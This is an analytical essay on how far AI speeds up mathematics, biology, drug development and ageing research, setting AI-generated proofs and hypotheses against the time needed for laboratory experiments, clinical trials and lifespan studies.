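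Translating proofs into Lean used to be very slow. Thomas Hales and a large team spent about 11 years using similar languages to produce a computer-checked proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack balls. But the proof of local smoothing was in Lean the day after the model found it. In mathematics, AI has sped up the checking as well as the thinking, so whole problems now go from open to settled in days.

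Mistakes still get through where nobody has written a formal version of a proof. In the October release, 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours because of errors, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and repaired 14 others within days.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) rejects the idea that the release advances mathematics, and calls for a science centred on human understanding. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complains that one AI-written paper buries its key idea and that the accompanying Lean proof gave him no understanding. OpenAI's own *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes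 its manuscripts as a form of "raw research data". These are serious complaints about what mathematics is for, but they don't bear on whether reasoning found the answers.

The same announcement included a rigorous construction of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks. Physicists had used the theory for half a century without a proof that it was mathematically sound. The construction provides that proof, but it can't show that real quarks obey the theory. Physicists learned that from collider experiments, as Kelly's analogy would suggest.

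### Counting the failures

A company that tries many problems and announces only its successes can make a model look much more reliable than it is. OpenAI published ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many attempts failed. Someone who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems.

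A set of problems chosen by outsiders avoids this difficulty. In February 2026 a group of leading mathematicians posed First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) gave attempts at all ten. OpenAI first thought it had six right, but *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) puts the number at five or more.

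| Occasion | Problems tried | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February 2026 | 10 | At least 5 | At least 50% |
| Ten results, August 2026 | About 500, by rumour | 10 | 2% |
| Release of October 2026 | About 4,000 | 372, about 234 of them fully | 9%, or 6% fully |

The rates don't show a trend, because the problems differed in difficulty and the models improved between February and October. The model left more than nine in ten of the October problems without a publishable result, which a reader of the headlines might not have guessed. These failures don't weaken the successes, because a proof that Lean accepts is equally good however many attempts came before it.

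Public record tables give another view because they include everybody's results. One table covers a puzzle about networks. If every airport has direct flights to at most a fixed number of others, and passengers can get between any two airports in at most a fixed number of flights, how many airports can there be? DeBardeleben reports that contributors replaced 192 records across 80 of the table's 126 categories between January and 7 October 2026. The historical entries are incomplete, and nobody has established how many of the new records are due to AI. But the burst coincided with the arrival of AI systems that can propose a network and check it at once, without a physical experiment.

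### A fact hidden in old numbers

Reasoning can sometimes also recover a fact about the world, if enough evidence of it survives. Many websites and devices rely on elliptic curves, a kind of equation, to prove their identity. The US government's standard curves came from "seed" numbers that the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied without saying where it got them. Some people suspected that the agency had picked seeds that let it secretly break the system. An NSA employee remembered making the seeds from a joke phrase, so people tried to guess the phrase.

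In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, that one of its internal models had found where the seeds used to generate the ECDSA curves came from in less than half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from a clock, which makes a deliberate weakness in the curves much less likely. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

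A correct guess about the seeds is easy to recognise. Each seed is 160 bits long. If the clock counted seconds, a decade contains about 315 million possible starting values, and a computer can try them all quickly. The chance that the wrong generator would match a given seed by luck on any of those tries is about

3.15 × 10⁸ ÷ 2¹⁶⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰

A match therefore rules out almost every other explanation. The human searchers had the same numbers, but also a recollection that misled them. Answering this question about past events took no new data, just a better idea of where to look. Ageing biology has large datasets too, but they contain nothing like a 160-bit answer to check a theory against.

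### An enzyme system with no known job

A computer can establish that a pattern is present in a DNA database, but it takes laboratory work to establish what the molecules do. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched such databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. That is nearly 20,000 hours of work, or about ten years for a person who works 2,000 hours a year.

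As of early October, nobody knew what the system was for. More database searches could suggest possible functions but couldn't confirm one. Biologists used database matches to propose a function for CRISPR, but they had to alter living bacteria to confirm it. Testing the new system might not take long, since bacteria grow quickly and biologists now know what kinds of function to look for.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search further than the company implied. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't read them.

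If Rodríguez Mestre is right about the steering, the 21 hours, like the week OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes, measure how long the machines ran but leave out what people already knew about where to direct them. The Copenhagen work would also mean that human biologists had reached the same result without 950 agents, though it presumably took them longer than a day.

### Ideas in two days, evidence in years

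Google's Co-Scientist, introduced in February 2025, is a system of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them against one another. In its best-known test, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria. His team had already found the answer but not published it. After two days, Co-Scientist ranked the right answer first. The DNA packs itself into a shell and takes tails from various viruses, and each kind of tail lets it enter different bacteria.

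News reports contrasted the two days Co-Scientist took with the decade the Imperial team had spent. That comparison exaggerates the time saved, because much of the decade went on experiments that raised the question and then confirmed the answer. Co-Scientist also had a strong hint from a 2023 paper by the Imperial team, which had shown that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The remaining step was to suppose that they could take more than one kind of tail. Still, the researchers had taken a long time to make that step, and Penadés said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years.

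Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, compared Co-Scientist's drug suggestions for liver scarring with his own by testing both on small clumps of liver tissue grown from human cells. Two of the three kinds of drug that Co-Scientist had suggested reduced the scarring. Neither of the two drugs Peltz had picked from the literature worked. With so few drugs tested, both successes would fall among Co-Scientist's three by chance 30% of the time if the source of the suggestion made no difference. Using Co-Scientist's suggestions did not shorten the time needed to grow the tissue.

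DeBardeleben notes that in all the laboratory tests of Co-Scientist, experts chose which proposals to try. The success rates therefore depend on both the system's proposals and the experts' choices.

Robin, a system that the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse described in 2025, made more of the choices itself. Its developers asked it for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old people. Robin read the literature and proposed helping the cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris. It suggested drugs, which people tested on cells in a dish. Robin analysed the results, proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, and then suggested more drugs. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, made the cells clear more debris.

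The project took about two and a half months from first concept to submitted paper. A good team without AI might have needed a year or more, but no one ran that comparison. Robin drew on a good deal of existing work, including research linking macular degeneration to the enzymes that ripasudil blocks. Robin's makers also chose a disease whose relevant cells are easy to test in a dish. The result comes from cells, so it provides little evidence about whether ripasudil would save anyone's sight.

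Edison Scientific, a spin-off from FutureHouse, released Kosmos in November 2025. Scientists give it a dataset and a goal, and for up to 12 hours it reads papers, writes code and tests ideas against the data, but it doesn't run experiments. It reads about 1,500 papers in an average run. Outside scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and judged 79% accurate. They confirmed 47 of 55 statements about data analysis and 23 of 28 about the literature, but only 11 of 19 that combined the two into an interpretation, the kind of statement that most resembles a discovery.

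Scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that one run did the equivalent of six months of their own work. That estimate covers reading and analysis but not the time other people spent collecting the dataset. Edison reported seven discoveries, three of which matched earlier findings by human scientists that Kosmos had not seen.

One of the new findings concerned ageing. In data from mice, Kosmos found that certain vulnerable brain cells make less of a group of proteins as they get older. These proteins normally keep a particular fat molecule on the inside of the cell's outer membrane. Without them, the molecule may appear on the outside, where it signals the brain's immune cells to eat the cell. Kosmos produced this plausible, specific idea in hours. But the data are observational, so to find out whether the decline does harm, somebody would have to restore the proteins in ageing mice and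 wait for the results.

| System | Time on ideas or analysis | Time on tests | Who chose the tests | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist (bacterial DNA) | 2 days | Years, already finished | Imperial team | Top suggestion correct |
| Robin (macular degeneration) | Within 2.5 months in all | Within the same 2.5 months | Robin, within a set-up people designed | One leading drug, in cells |
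| Kosmos | Up to 12 hours | None; used existing data | Not applicable | 79% of checked statements accurate |

### Laboratories that run themselves

A machine that also handles the samples doesn't have to wait for a person to run the experiments it suggests. Such machines are older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King's team built to study yeast. Adam kept a list of competing hypotheses about what genes do, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and updated the probability of each hypothesis. In 2009 the team reported that Adam had made new discoveries, which they confirmed by hand. Adam could start more than 1,000 experiments a day, but each took up to five days because the yeast had to grow.

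Gains in speed since then vary widely, and the figures that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected show why. An automated chemistry system made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120, only 1.7 times faster. A robot that picks out bacterial colonies handled 2,000 an hour, more than 20 times the manual rate, but the colonies grew no faster. One materials laboratory shortened the physical process itself, cutting the time needed to bake a powder into a solid from between two and six hours to ten minutes. Biologists can't do the same with cells, which die if heated much above their normal temperature.

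A project to improve proteins, in which AI chose the experiments, took six months, including shipping delays. Such projects usually take six to twelve months. The researchers thought that better planning could cut the time to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. If they are right, more than nine-tenths of the six months was avoidable delay. This is good news for people who expect AI to speed up research, because removing such delays takes organisation and equipment but no new science. It would help least in fields such as ageing, where most of the waiting is for biological processes.

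Faster experiments are of limited use if the results are misread. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make 58 inorganic materials that its developers believed nobody had made before. Over 17 days, it chose recipes with the help of models trained on published ones and reported making 41 of the materials. Chemists who re-examined the data concluded that it had not made any new material. Many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were less ordered than the analysis software allowed for. Better reasoning about the same measurements would have caught the mistake, so Anissimov and Yudkowsky could fairly cite this as a case where the problem was a lack of reasoning.

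### What became faster

AI has clearly shortened reading, proposing ideas, writing code and analysing data, which now take hours or days instead of months. Automation has sped up sample handling by widely varying amounts. None of these systems has been shown to make a cell respond to a drug sooner. They reduced waiting mainly by choosing better tests, as when Co-Scientist's suggestions for the liver worked and Peltz's did not, but the evidence for this is thin. The best-measured example is the design of binding proteins, including those designed by GPT-6.

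The laboratory record is also more exposed to selective reporting than the mathematical one. Google, FutureHouse and Edison all chose which projects to describe, and none has published anything like OpenAI's count of 4,000 attempts. In mathematics this affects only the success rate. In biology it affects whether the successes are real, because useless drugs sometimes appear to work. If a laboratory tests 20 useless drugs and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks effective is

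1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An AI that proposes thousands of candidates makes this problem worse unless people know how many it tried. The proof checker Lean can check a suspicious proof overnight, but checking a suspicious drug result means repeating the experiment on cells, which takes as long as it did the first time.

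## Why drug trials take years

A drug that works on cells in a dish still has to be tested on animals and people. Getting from idea to approval takes 10 to 15 years, according to a recent review, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, and only about one in ten of the drugs that enter human trials wins approval. How much a superintelligence could shorten this depends on what causes the delays. Some are biological, while others are statistical, organisational or legal.

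### From molecule to approval

Developers usually spend several years on laboratory and animal work before they test a drug in people. Animal safety studies take up part of that time. For a drug that patients will take for years, regulators generally want six months of dosing in rodents and nine in another species, though some of this can overlap with early human trials. Before starting human trials in the United States, the developer sends its results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object.

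Human trials have three phases. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 gives the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, tracked how drugs moved through these phases between 2011 and 2020.

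| Stage | Average time | Share that succeed | Main sources of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | Raising the dose step by step (biological), setting up (organisational) |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | Finding patients (organisational), waiting for them to respond (biological) |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | Needing many patients (statistical), long follow-up (biological) |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% | Examining the evidence (legal) |

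The times add up to 10.5 years, and multiplying the four success rates gives an overall rate of 7.9%. Other estimates differ, depending on which drugs they include. Science Friday's *How AI Supercharges Drug Research* cites an MIT study that found a success rate of 13.8%. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei puts the typical time in the regulatory pipeline at seven to eight years.

Averages don't show how much of this time researchers spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond. On their podcast Hard Drugs, Dattani and Trefethen discuss a schizophrenia treatment that began as a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that the drug, xanomeline, reduced patients' hallucinations. It also caused vomiting and stomach pain, so they shelved it. Other researchers later combined it with trospium, which blocks its effects in the gut but not in the brain, and the FDA approved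 the combination in 2024.

The main trials treated each patient for only five weeks, but approval came six years after the first one began. Year-long safety studies explain part of the gap. Much of the rest was presumably spent on organisational work, such as finding patients and preparing the next trial. There was also a delay before the trials, because both ingredients existed long before anyone thought of combining them.

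### A vaccine designed in two days

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Within two days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on a vaccine design. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December.

| Period in 2020 | Days | What filled the time |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January | 2 | Designing the vaccine |
| 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Making and checking the first batch, early animal tests |
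| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Early human trials, choosing a dose, preparing for phase 3 |
| 27 July to 16 November | 112 | Recruiting 30,000 people, giving two doses, waiting for infections |
| 16 November to 18 December | 32 | More safety data, a final count of cases, review |

A superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have cut the total from 342 days to 340. (Asterisk's *From Warp Speed to 100 Days* gives 326 days for the first highly effective vaccine, which fits the date when Britain authorised a similar one from Pfizer and BioNTech.)

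Part of the wait in phase 3 was biological. Volunteers got two doses four weeks apart, and researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose, to give the immune system time to respond. The rest was mainly statistical, because the researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus in everyday life. They planned a final analysis after 151 cases. By 16 November there had been 95 cases, 90 in the placebo group and five in the equally large vaccine group. The vaccine had therefore prevented about 94% of cases (1 − 5/90).

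Companies normally finish one phase before paying for the next, in case the drug fails. Moderna started phase 2 while it was still following its phase 1 volunteers, and it manufactured doses before anyone knew whether they worked. The US government covered much of the financial risk, committing about $2.5 billion by August. Overlapping these steps saved a lot of time, though it didn't make any single test faster.

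The two days of design depended on many years of experiments. The vaccine teaches the immune system to recognise the virus's spike protein, which changes shape when the virus enters a cell. Antibodies work best against the shape it has before entry. While studying MERS, a related virus that appeared in 2012, researchers found that replacing two of the spike's amino acids locks the protein in that shape. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had reported in 2005 that a chemical change to RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, prevents a harmful immune reaction to it. Other scientists had spent decades developing the fatty particles that carry RNA into cells. An AI that knew only the virus's sequence would have lacked these findings and methods.

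In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* estimates that such trials could have taken two months, compared with four for phase 3, making the vaccines available about two months sooner. They would also have needed far fewer people. When British researchers infected unvaccinated volunteers in 2021, about half of them caught the virus. At that rate, 20 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated volunteers would usually be enough to show that a vaccine prevents 95% of infections.

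In *My vaccine crackpottery*, Aaronson wrote that tens of thousands of people were willing to join challenge trials, and that mass manufacturing should also have started months earlier. The obstacles were therefore largely ethical and legal. But challenge trials mostly use healthy young adults, so they would have shown little about protection in old people, who were most at risk. They are also too small to find rare side effects; even Moderna's trial of 30,000 people didn't reveal that the vaccine occasionally causes heart inflammation in young men.

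Amodei writes that the RNA vaccines took nine months to approve and arguably should have taken about two. The nine months evidently start with the first human dose. Two doses and the wait for an immune response take six weeks, so two months would leave less than three weeks to infect volunteers, see who falls ill and review the results. This might have been possible if researchers had prepared a dose of the virus in advance and regulators had accepted far less safety data.

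### Could better drugs cut trials to a year?

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying much more computing power if it expected the equivalent of a country of geniuses within a few years. Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then said "suppose it takes a year" and moved on, according to Patel's transcript.

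Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, attributed the one-year figure to Amodei in a reply for Asimov Press. She was wrong about the interview, but the figure fairly represents Amodei's position, since *Machines of Loving Grace* had put the time for a very effective drug at about a year from start to finish.

Teslo argues that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but researchers still have to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, ship the drug there and satisfy the regulator. They must also wait for the endpoint, the outcome the trial measures. In chronic diseases, and above all in ageing, the outcomes that matter most, such as disability or death, can take years to appear.

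Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, is Teslo's main example. Researchers can imitate the disease in rats by removing the ovaries, and the rats' response to a drug predicts women's response unusually well. As a result, 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

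Teslo blames these costs for the lack of investment. They are probably not the only reason, because a new osteoporosis drug also has to compete with effective existing ones, some of them cheap. But a 2015 study of cancer research, which Teslo cites, supports the cost explanation. It found that blood cancers, for which the FDA usually accepts quick measurements, attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours, for which it accepts them only about half the time.

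Teslo's last argument is that AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells and animals, which imperfectly predict how drugs will work in people. To design drugs that almost never fail, these systems would need much more data from human trials, and that data can be collected only as fast as the trials run. Teslo therefore wants more and faster early trials. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee has approved them and the regulator has been told. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast as US sites.

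### What a larger effect saves

The best reply to Teslo is that a drug's quality does affect how long its trial takes. As Amodei points out, drugs with larger effects need smaller trials. The number of patients needed in each of two equal groups is roughly

*n* = 10.5 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the share of patients who suffer the bad outcome on the usual treatment and *p*₂ the share on the new one. The constant 10.5 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence.

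Suppose 6% of osteoporosis patients on the usual treatment break a bone within three years, and hospitals can recruit 500 patients a month.

| Share of these fractures the new drug prevents | Patients needed | Recruitment | Follow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14,900 | 30 months | 36 months | 66 months |
| 50% | 2,000 | 4 months | 36 months | 40 months |
| 90% | 450 | 1 month | 36 months | 37 months |

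The best drug needs a trial about 33 times smaller and far cheaper, but the trial finishes less than twice as fast. The developer could instead save time by keeping all 14,900 patients and shortening the follow-up. A drug that prevented half the fractures could then show its benefit after about five months of follow-up, if it worked from the first day. But bone responds slowly, and recruiting that many people would again take 30 months unless more hospitals joined.

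So the reply to Teslo works well where trials are long because drugs have small effects, and less well where the body changes slowly. Safety also limits how small a trial can be, because preventing more fractures doesn't make a drug's rare side effects easier to find. The smallest trial gave the drug to 225 people, so if a side effect strikes one person in 1,000, there is only a 20% chance that the trial would include even one case.

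Even the leukaemia drug imatinib, which was tested and approved unusually quickly, took nearly three years to get from the first patient's dose to approval. In an early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of 54 patients on the higher doses, and the FDA reviewed the application in about ten weeks in 2001.

A reader who replied to Teslo on Asimov Press argued that an AI at least as clever as the best researchers would not only design better drugs but might also find tests 100 times faster than trials, perhaps using organs grown in a laboratory. The reader added that if every patient in a trial were perfectly healthy after a few months, nobody would insist on 15 years of follow-up. Someone objected that John von Neumann was brilliant but no better at finding drugs than an average pharmaceutical scientist today. The reader answered that von Neumann's work on computers had since helped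 to discover countless drugs. That is a good answer, but the help took decades to arrive, and researchers would still need to check the faster tests against results in patients.

Researchers can also shorten trials with a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for the slow outcome that matters, as bone density does for fractures. Teslo reports that it took 12 years to get this measure officially accepted, and blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process more than any gap in the science. Amodei hopes AI will help develop surrogates, and wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dose once those predictions prove reliable.

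Knowledge already replaces some trials of biosimilars, which are close copies of complex medicines such as antibodies. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026) explains that laboratory methods can often compare a copy with the original so precisely that a trial of its effectiveness adds little, and the FDA increasingly accepts this. But the original has already been tested in patients. A drug with a new target in Alzheimer's disease has no such record, so the essay would require a real trial however strongly an algorithm predicted success.

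### More candidates, fewer drugs

Drug companies have already had decades of faster discovery, with disappointing results. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over 60 years (Scientific American, *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*). They named the trend Eroom's law after Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip), with "Moore" spelled backwards.

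Meanwhile, the tools improved. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) note that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster.

*Academic medical centers as innovation ecosystems to address population –omics challenges* lists the four causes that Scannell's team proposed in 2012:

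- Regulators had become more cautious.
- New drugs had to beat better existing ones.
- Companies had spent money indiscriminately.
- Companies had assumed that testing more compounds would produce more successful drugs.

Scannell and Bosley developed the last of these into a theory. They argue that the most important factor is predictive validity, which is how well results in a model system, such as a mouse, predict results in people. They measure it as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is useless.

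A simple calculation shows why it matters so much. Suppose the quality of drug candidates follows a bell curve, and a laboratory tests *N* of them and picks the one with the highest score. On average, its true quality in people will exceed that of a typical candidate by

*ρ* × *m*(*N*)

standard deviations, where *ρ* is the predictive validity of the test and *m*(*N*) is the average top score among *N* candidates. For 1,000 candidates *m* is 3.24, and for 10,000 it is 3.85. With a validity of 0.5, testing 1,000 candidates gives 1.62. Testing ten times as many raises this to 1.93, while keeping to 1,000 and improving the validity to 0.6 gives 1.94. Scannell and Bosley's fuller model agrees that a gain of 0.1 in validity is often worth more than a tenfold increase in the number of candidates.

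Their explanation for Eroom's law is that models that predict well soon lead to effective drugs, and researchers then move on to diseases whose models predict badly. This is a hypothesis, because nobody can measure predictive validity precisely without testing many drugs both in the model and in people. But it fits the rise in approvals since about 2012, which they attribute to better models of rare diseases and cancers with simple genetic causes.

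An AI could therefore achieve much more by improving predictive validity than by only proposing more candidates, which is what chemists did in the 1990s. Some of the information it needs already exists. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetic data supported the link between their target and the disease.

### The record of AI-discovered drugs

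Transformer reported that no AI-discovered drug had reached the market by mid-2026. Many are in trials. According to CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*, Insilico Medicine, which developed the lung drug rentosertib, says it has used generative AI to develop at least 28 drugs, nearly half of which are already in trials.

In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in clinical trials. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, far above the usual 52%. This suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, although the developers may also have chosen safer targets. In phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, four of ten had succeeded. If the true rate were the usual 29%, four or more successes in ten would happen about a third of the time, so the count is too small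 to show whether AI has made drugs more effective.

Trefethen, who funds medical research at Open Philanthropy, describes a common view among drug developers that most bottlenecks come after discovery. Drugs affect molecules they weren't meant to, trials cost too much, new kinds of treatment are hard to manufacture, and health systems fail to deliver medicines to people who need them. Better prediction could help most with unwanted effects and least with delivery, where Amodei agrees that progress can be slow. He reminded Patel that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio, decades after the vaccine arrived.

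## What it would take to show that ageing has been slowed

Treatments for ageing, Kelly's example, are harder to test than treatments for most diseases, because the outcomes that matter are how long people live and how long they stay well. A psychiatrist can see within five weeks whether a drug has reduced a patient's hallucinations, but a trial of a drug meant to slow ageing has to follow patients long enough for them to age.

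### What changes as a body ages

Actuaries measure ageing by the risk of death. In 1825 one of them, Benjamin Gompertz, noticed that after early adulthood the risk grows by about the same percentage with every year of age. In rich countries today it doubles roughly every eight years:

*m*(*x*) = *m*(70) × 2^((*x* − 70)/8)

Here *m*(*x*) is the chance of dying within a year at age *x*. It is about 2% at 70, so the formula gives 4% at 78 and 8% at 86.

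This steep rise is the main reason to treat ageing instead of one disease at a time. Cancer causes about a fifth of deaths in the United States, so curing every cancer would cut the risk of death by about 20%. A 70-year-old would then have the same risk as someone only 2.6 years younger.

As we age, many things go wrong inside our cells at once. DNA collects damage, telomeres shorten, misfolded proteins pile up, and the chemical marks that tell a cell which genes to use drift out of place. Some cells, called senescent cells, stop dividing but don't die, and they release inflammatory substances into the blood, as the University of Minnesota's *The human body's aging clock keeps its own time* explains. An influential 2013 review grouped these changes into nine "hallmarks of ageing", and the latest version has twelve. Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and colleagues (2025) admit in *Age-related diseases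 as a testbed for anti-aging therapeutics* that the boundaries are blurred. For example, inflammation can hardly be separated from the other hallmarks.

Biologists agree that these changes happen, but not on which of them drive the others. The investment bank Stifel argues that ageing is understood well enough for drug development and names two types of cell damage as central causes. Some researchers think of ageing as accumulated damage, and others as a loss of information that cells could recover. Researchers also disagree about whether human life has a fixed limit. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, reports that many estimates put the limit near 150 years.

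### Repair without a theory

Kelly assumed that a cure would have to wait until someone understood how cells age. Anissimov replied that repairing the damage might be enough, an approach the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey has argued for since about 2000. De Grey lists seven kinds of damage and proposes a treatment to remove or repair each one, without working out how the body's chemistry produces the damage.

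Medicine has often found treatments and methods that work before anyone could explain them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained its action in 1971. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi turned adult mouse cells back into something like embryonic ones. They started with 24 genes that seemed likely to matter, left them out one at a time, and found that four were enough, without needing a theory of how those four worked.

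But they did need the experiments, and they were lucky that a dish of cells shows success within weeks. Using the repair argument against Kelly weakens his premise that a cure requires understanding, but it strengthens his conclusion that a cure requires tests, because a repairer with no theory has few other ways to find out what works.

Repairing the damage of ageing also requires knowing which damage matters. The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab clears away much of the amyloid protein that builds up in patients' brains. Over 18 months in its main trial, patients on the drug still got worse, but 27% more slowly than those on a placebo. The treatment may have come too late, or the protein may be only part of the problem.

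### Three years in mice

The best evidence that a drug can slow ageing in a mammal comes from the Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging has funded since the early 2000s. Laboratories in Maine, Michigan and Texas each give the same drug to the same kind of mice and record when the mice die. The mice are a cross of four inbred strains, so no two are genetically identical, and a positive result can't be due to a drug that works only in one unusual strain. The groups are large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change in lifespan, even if one laboratory's data are lost.

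In 2009 the programme reported that rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take to suppress their immune systems, lengthened the lives of mice. The age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males. In later tests with a higher dose and an earlier start, median lifespan rose by about a quarter in both sexes.

In the 2009 study, the researchers had meant to start with younger mice, but rapamycin broke down in the food. By the time they found a coating that protected it, the mice were 20 months old, very roughly equivalent to 60 in a person. The drug still worked, which may be the most useful fact about rapamycin for people who are already old. Nobody had reasoned out beforehand that it would work when started so late.

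The programme has tested more than 50 treatments, each backed by a scientific argument, and only about a dozen have lengthened life in at least one sex. Resveratrol, a compound in red wine, had lengthened the lives of mice on a fatty diet in earlier work by David Sinclair of Harvard and others, but it failed in the programme's mice, which ate normally. Some drugs worked in males and did little or nothing for females. Given the low success rate, a superintelligence might well have picked better candidates, but it could not have sped up the tests, which run until nearly all the mice are dead, over three years after birth.

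### From mice to people

Mice are a questionable model for human ageing. Most laboratory mice die of cancer, and hardly any have heart attacks. People also live about 30 times as long as mice, so human bodies must already have much protection that mice lack. A drug that makes up for what mice are missing might therefore add nothing in people.

Research on eating less shows how long it can take to get even a qualified answer about whether a treatment slows ageing. Eating less lengthens the lives of many mice, sometimes by a third or more, and in the late 1980s two American teams began testing it on rhesus monkeys. The Wisconsin team reported a benefit in 2009, but the National Institute on Aging's team reported in 2012 that its underfed monkeys had lived no longer than those on a normal diet. In a joint analysis in 2017, the teams attributed much of the disagreement to differences in what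 the monkeys ate and the age at which they started eating less. The work took about 30 years, in an animal that lives less than half as long as a person.

No trial of rapamycin in people has been large or long enough to show an effect on lifespan. A review of 22 human trials, cited in the published *Peer Review File* of a 2026 ageing study, found a median of 38 participants and a median length of 82 days. The mouse result is seventeen years old, and much of the delay since then is due to money and organisation. Rapamycin's patents have expired, so no company would earn much from a trial of many thousands of healthy people.

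The same problem has held up TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), the best-known plan for a human trial. Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug. The physician Nir Barzilai and colleagues proposed giving it or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 who did not have diabetes, and following them for six years. They would measure how long each person went before a heart attack, a stroke, heart failure, cancer, dementia or death. Barzilai's group discussed the design with the FDA in 2015, hoping to set a precedent for approving drugs against ageing itself. Ten years later the trial had still not started because it was not fully funded.

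It is unclear whether metformin deserves the trial. A 2014 study of British medical records found that diabetics on metformin outlived similar people without diabetes, but a later Danish study did not confirm it. The British comparison may have been misleading, because doctors move patients whose diabetes worsens on to other drugs, which leaves the healthier patients on metformin alone. In the Interventions Testing Program, metformin by itself did not significantly lengthen the lives of mice. These findings cast doubt on the drug, but they also strengthen the case for a trial, since more studies of records like the British ones would have the same bias.

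### How many deaths a trial needs

Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by 20%, as much as curing all cancer would. A trial with two equal groups needs roughly this many deaths in total to detect it:

*d* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 0.8)² ≈ 630

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The required number of deaths is the same however many people take part. If 10,000 people in their early 70s join, and the untreated half die at 2.5% a year, the two groups will have about 225 deaths in the first year. At that rate, the trial would take a little under three years.

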